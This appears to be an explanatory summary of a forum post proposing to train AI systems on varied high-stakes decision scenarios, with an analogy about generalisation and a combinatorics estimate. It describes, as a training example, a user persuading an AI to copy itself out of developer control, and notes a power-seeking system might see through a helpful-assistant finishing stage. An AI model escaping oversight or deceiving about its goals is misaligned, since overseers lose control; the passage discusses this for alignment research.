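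A forum post from January 2026, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, applies the case for wider coverage to AI systems' values and goals. Developers now train mostly on ordinary chats and small tasks, and hope that good behaviour there carries over to much larger decisions. The post proposes training directly on some of those decisions. In one example, a user argues convincingly that an AI system should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. Developers would generate many versions of each decision, varying the details, context and length.

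The post compares training data to an island. If a network learns to recognize forks from examples with three and five tines, a fork with four tines is like a lake on the island, surrounded by familiar examples. A fork with six is like a bay, familiar in every way but one. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is far out at sea. The forks with four and six tines are new only in their number of tines, so the comparison is only partly about novel combinations. The example of the persuasive user is a better fit, because AI systems have probably encountered persuasive users, disasters and requests to copy files separately.

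With 20 kinds of decision, 50 contexts and 30 kinds of argument, 1,500 well-chosen scenarios can include every pair but only 5% of the 30,000 possible triples. This may be enough if the right decision rarely depends on all three together. The experiments with held-out combinations give some reason to expect that variety helps, though the post reports no measurements.

Its author also warns that such training could backfire. If most of a system's training rewards it for pursuing power, a short final stage that teaches it to call itself a helpful assistant amounts to a lie, which a capable system might eventually recognize. More variety in that final stage wouldn't remove the conflict with the earlier training.

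Labeling the new scenarios is also difficult. The post suggests something like Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges answers against written principles, but the scenarios would be novel combinations for that judge too. If it misjudged a persuasive argument for escaping control, training on a thousand variations would reinforce the mistake. People would need to check the judge on these scenarios before developers used its scores for training.
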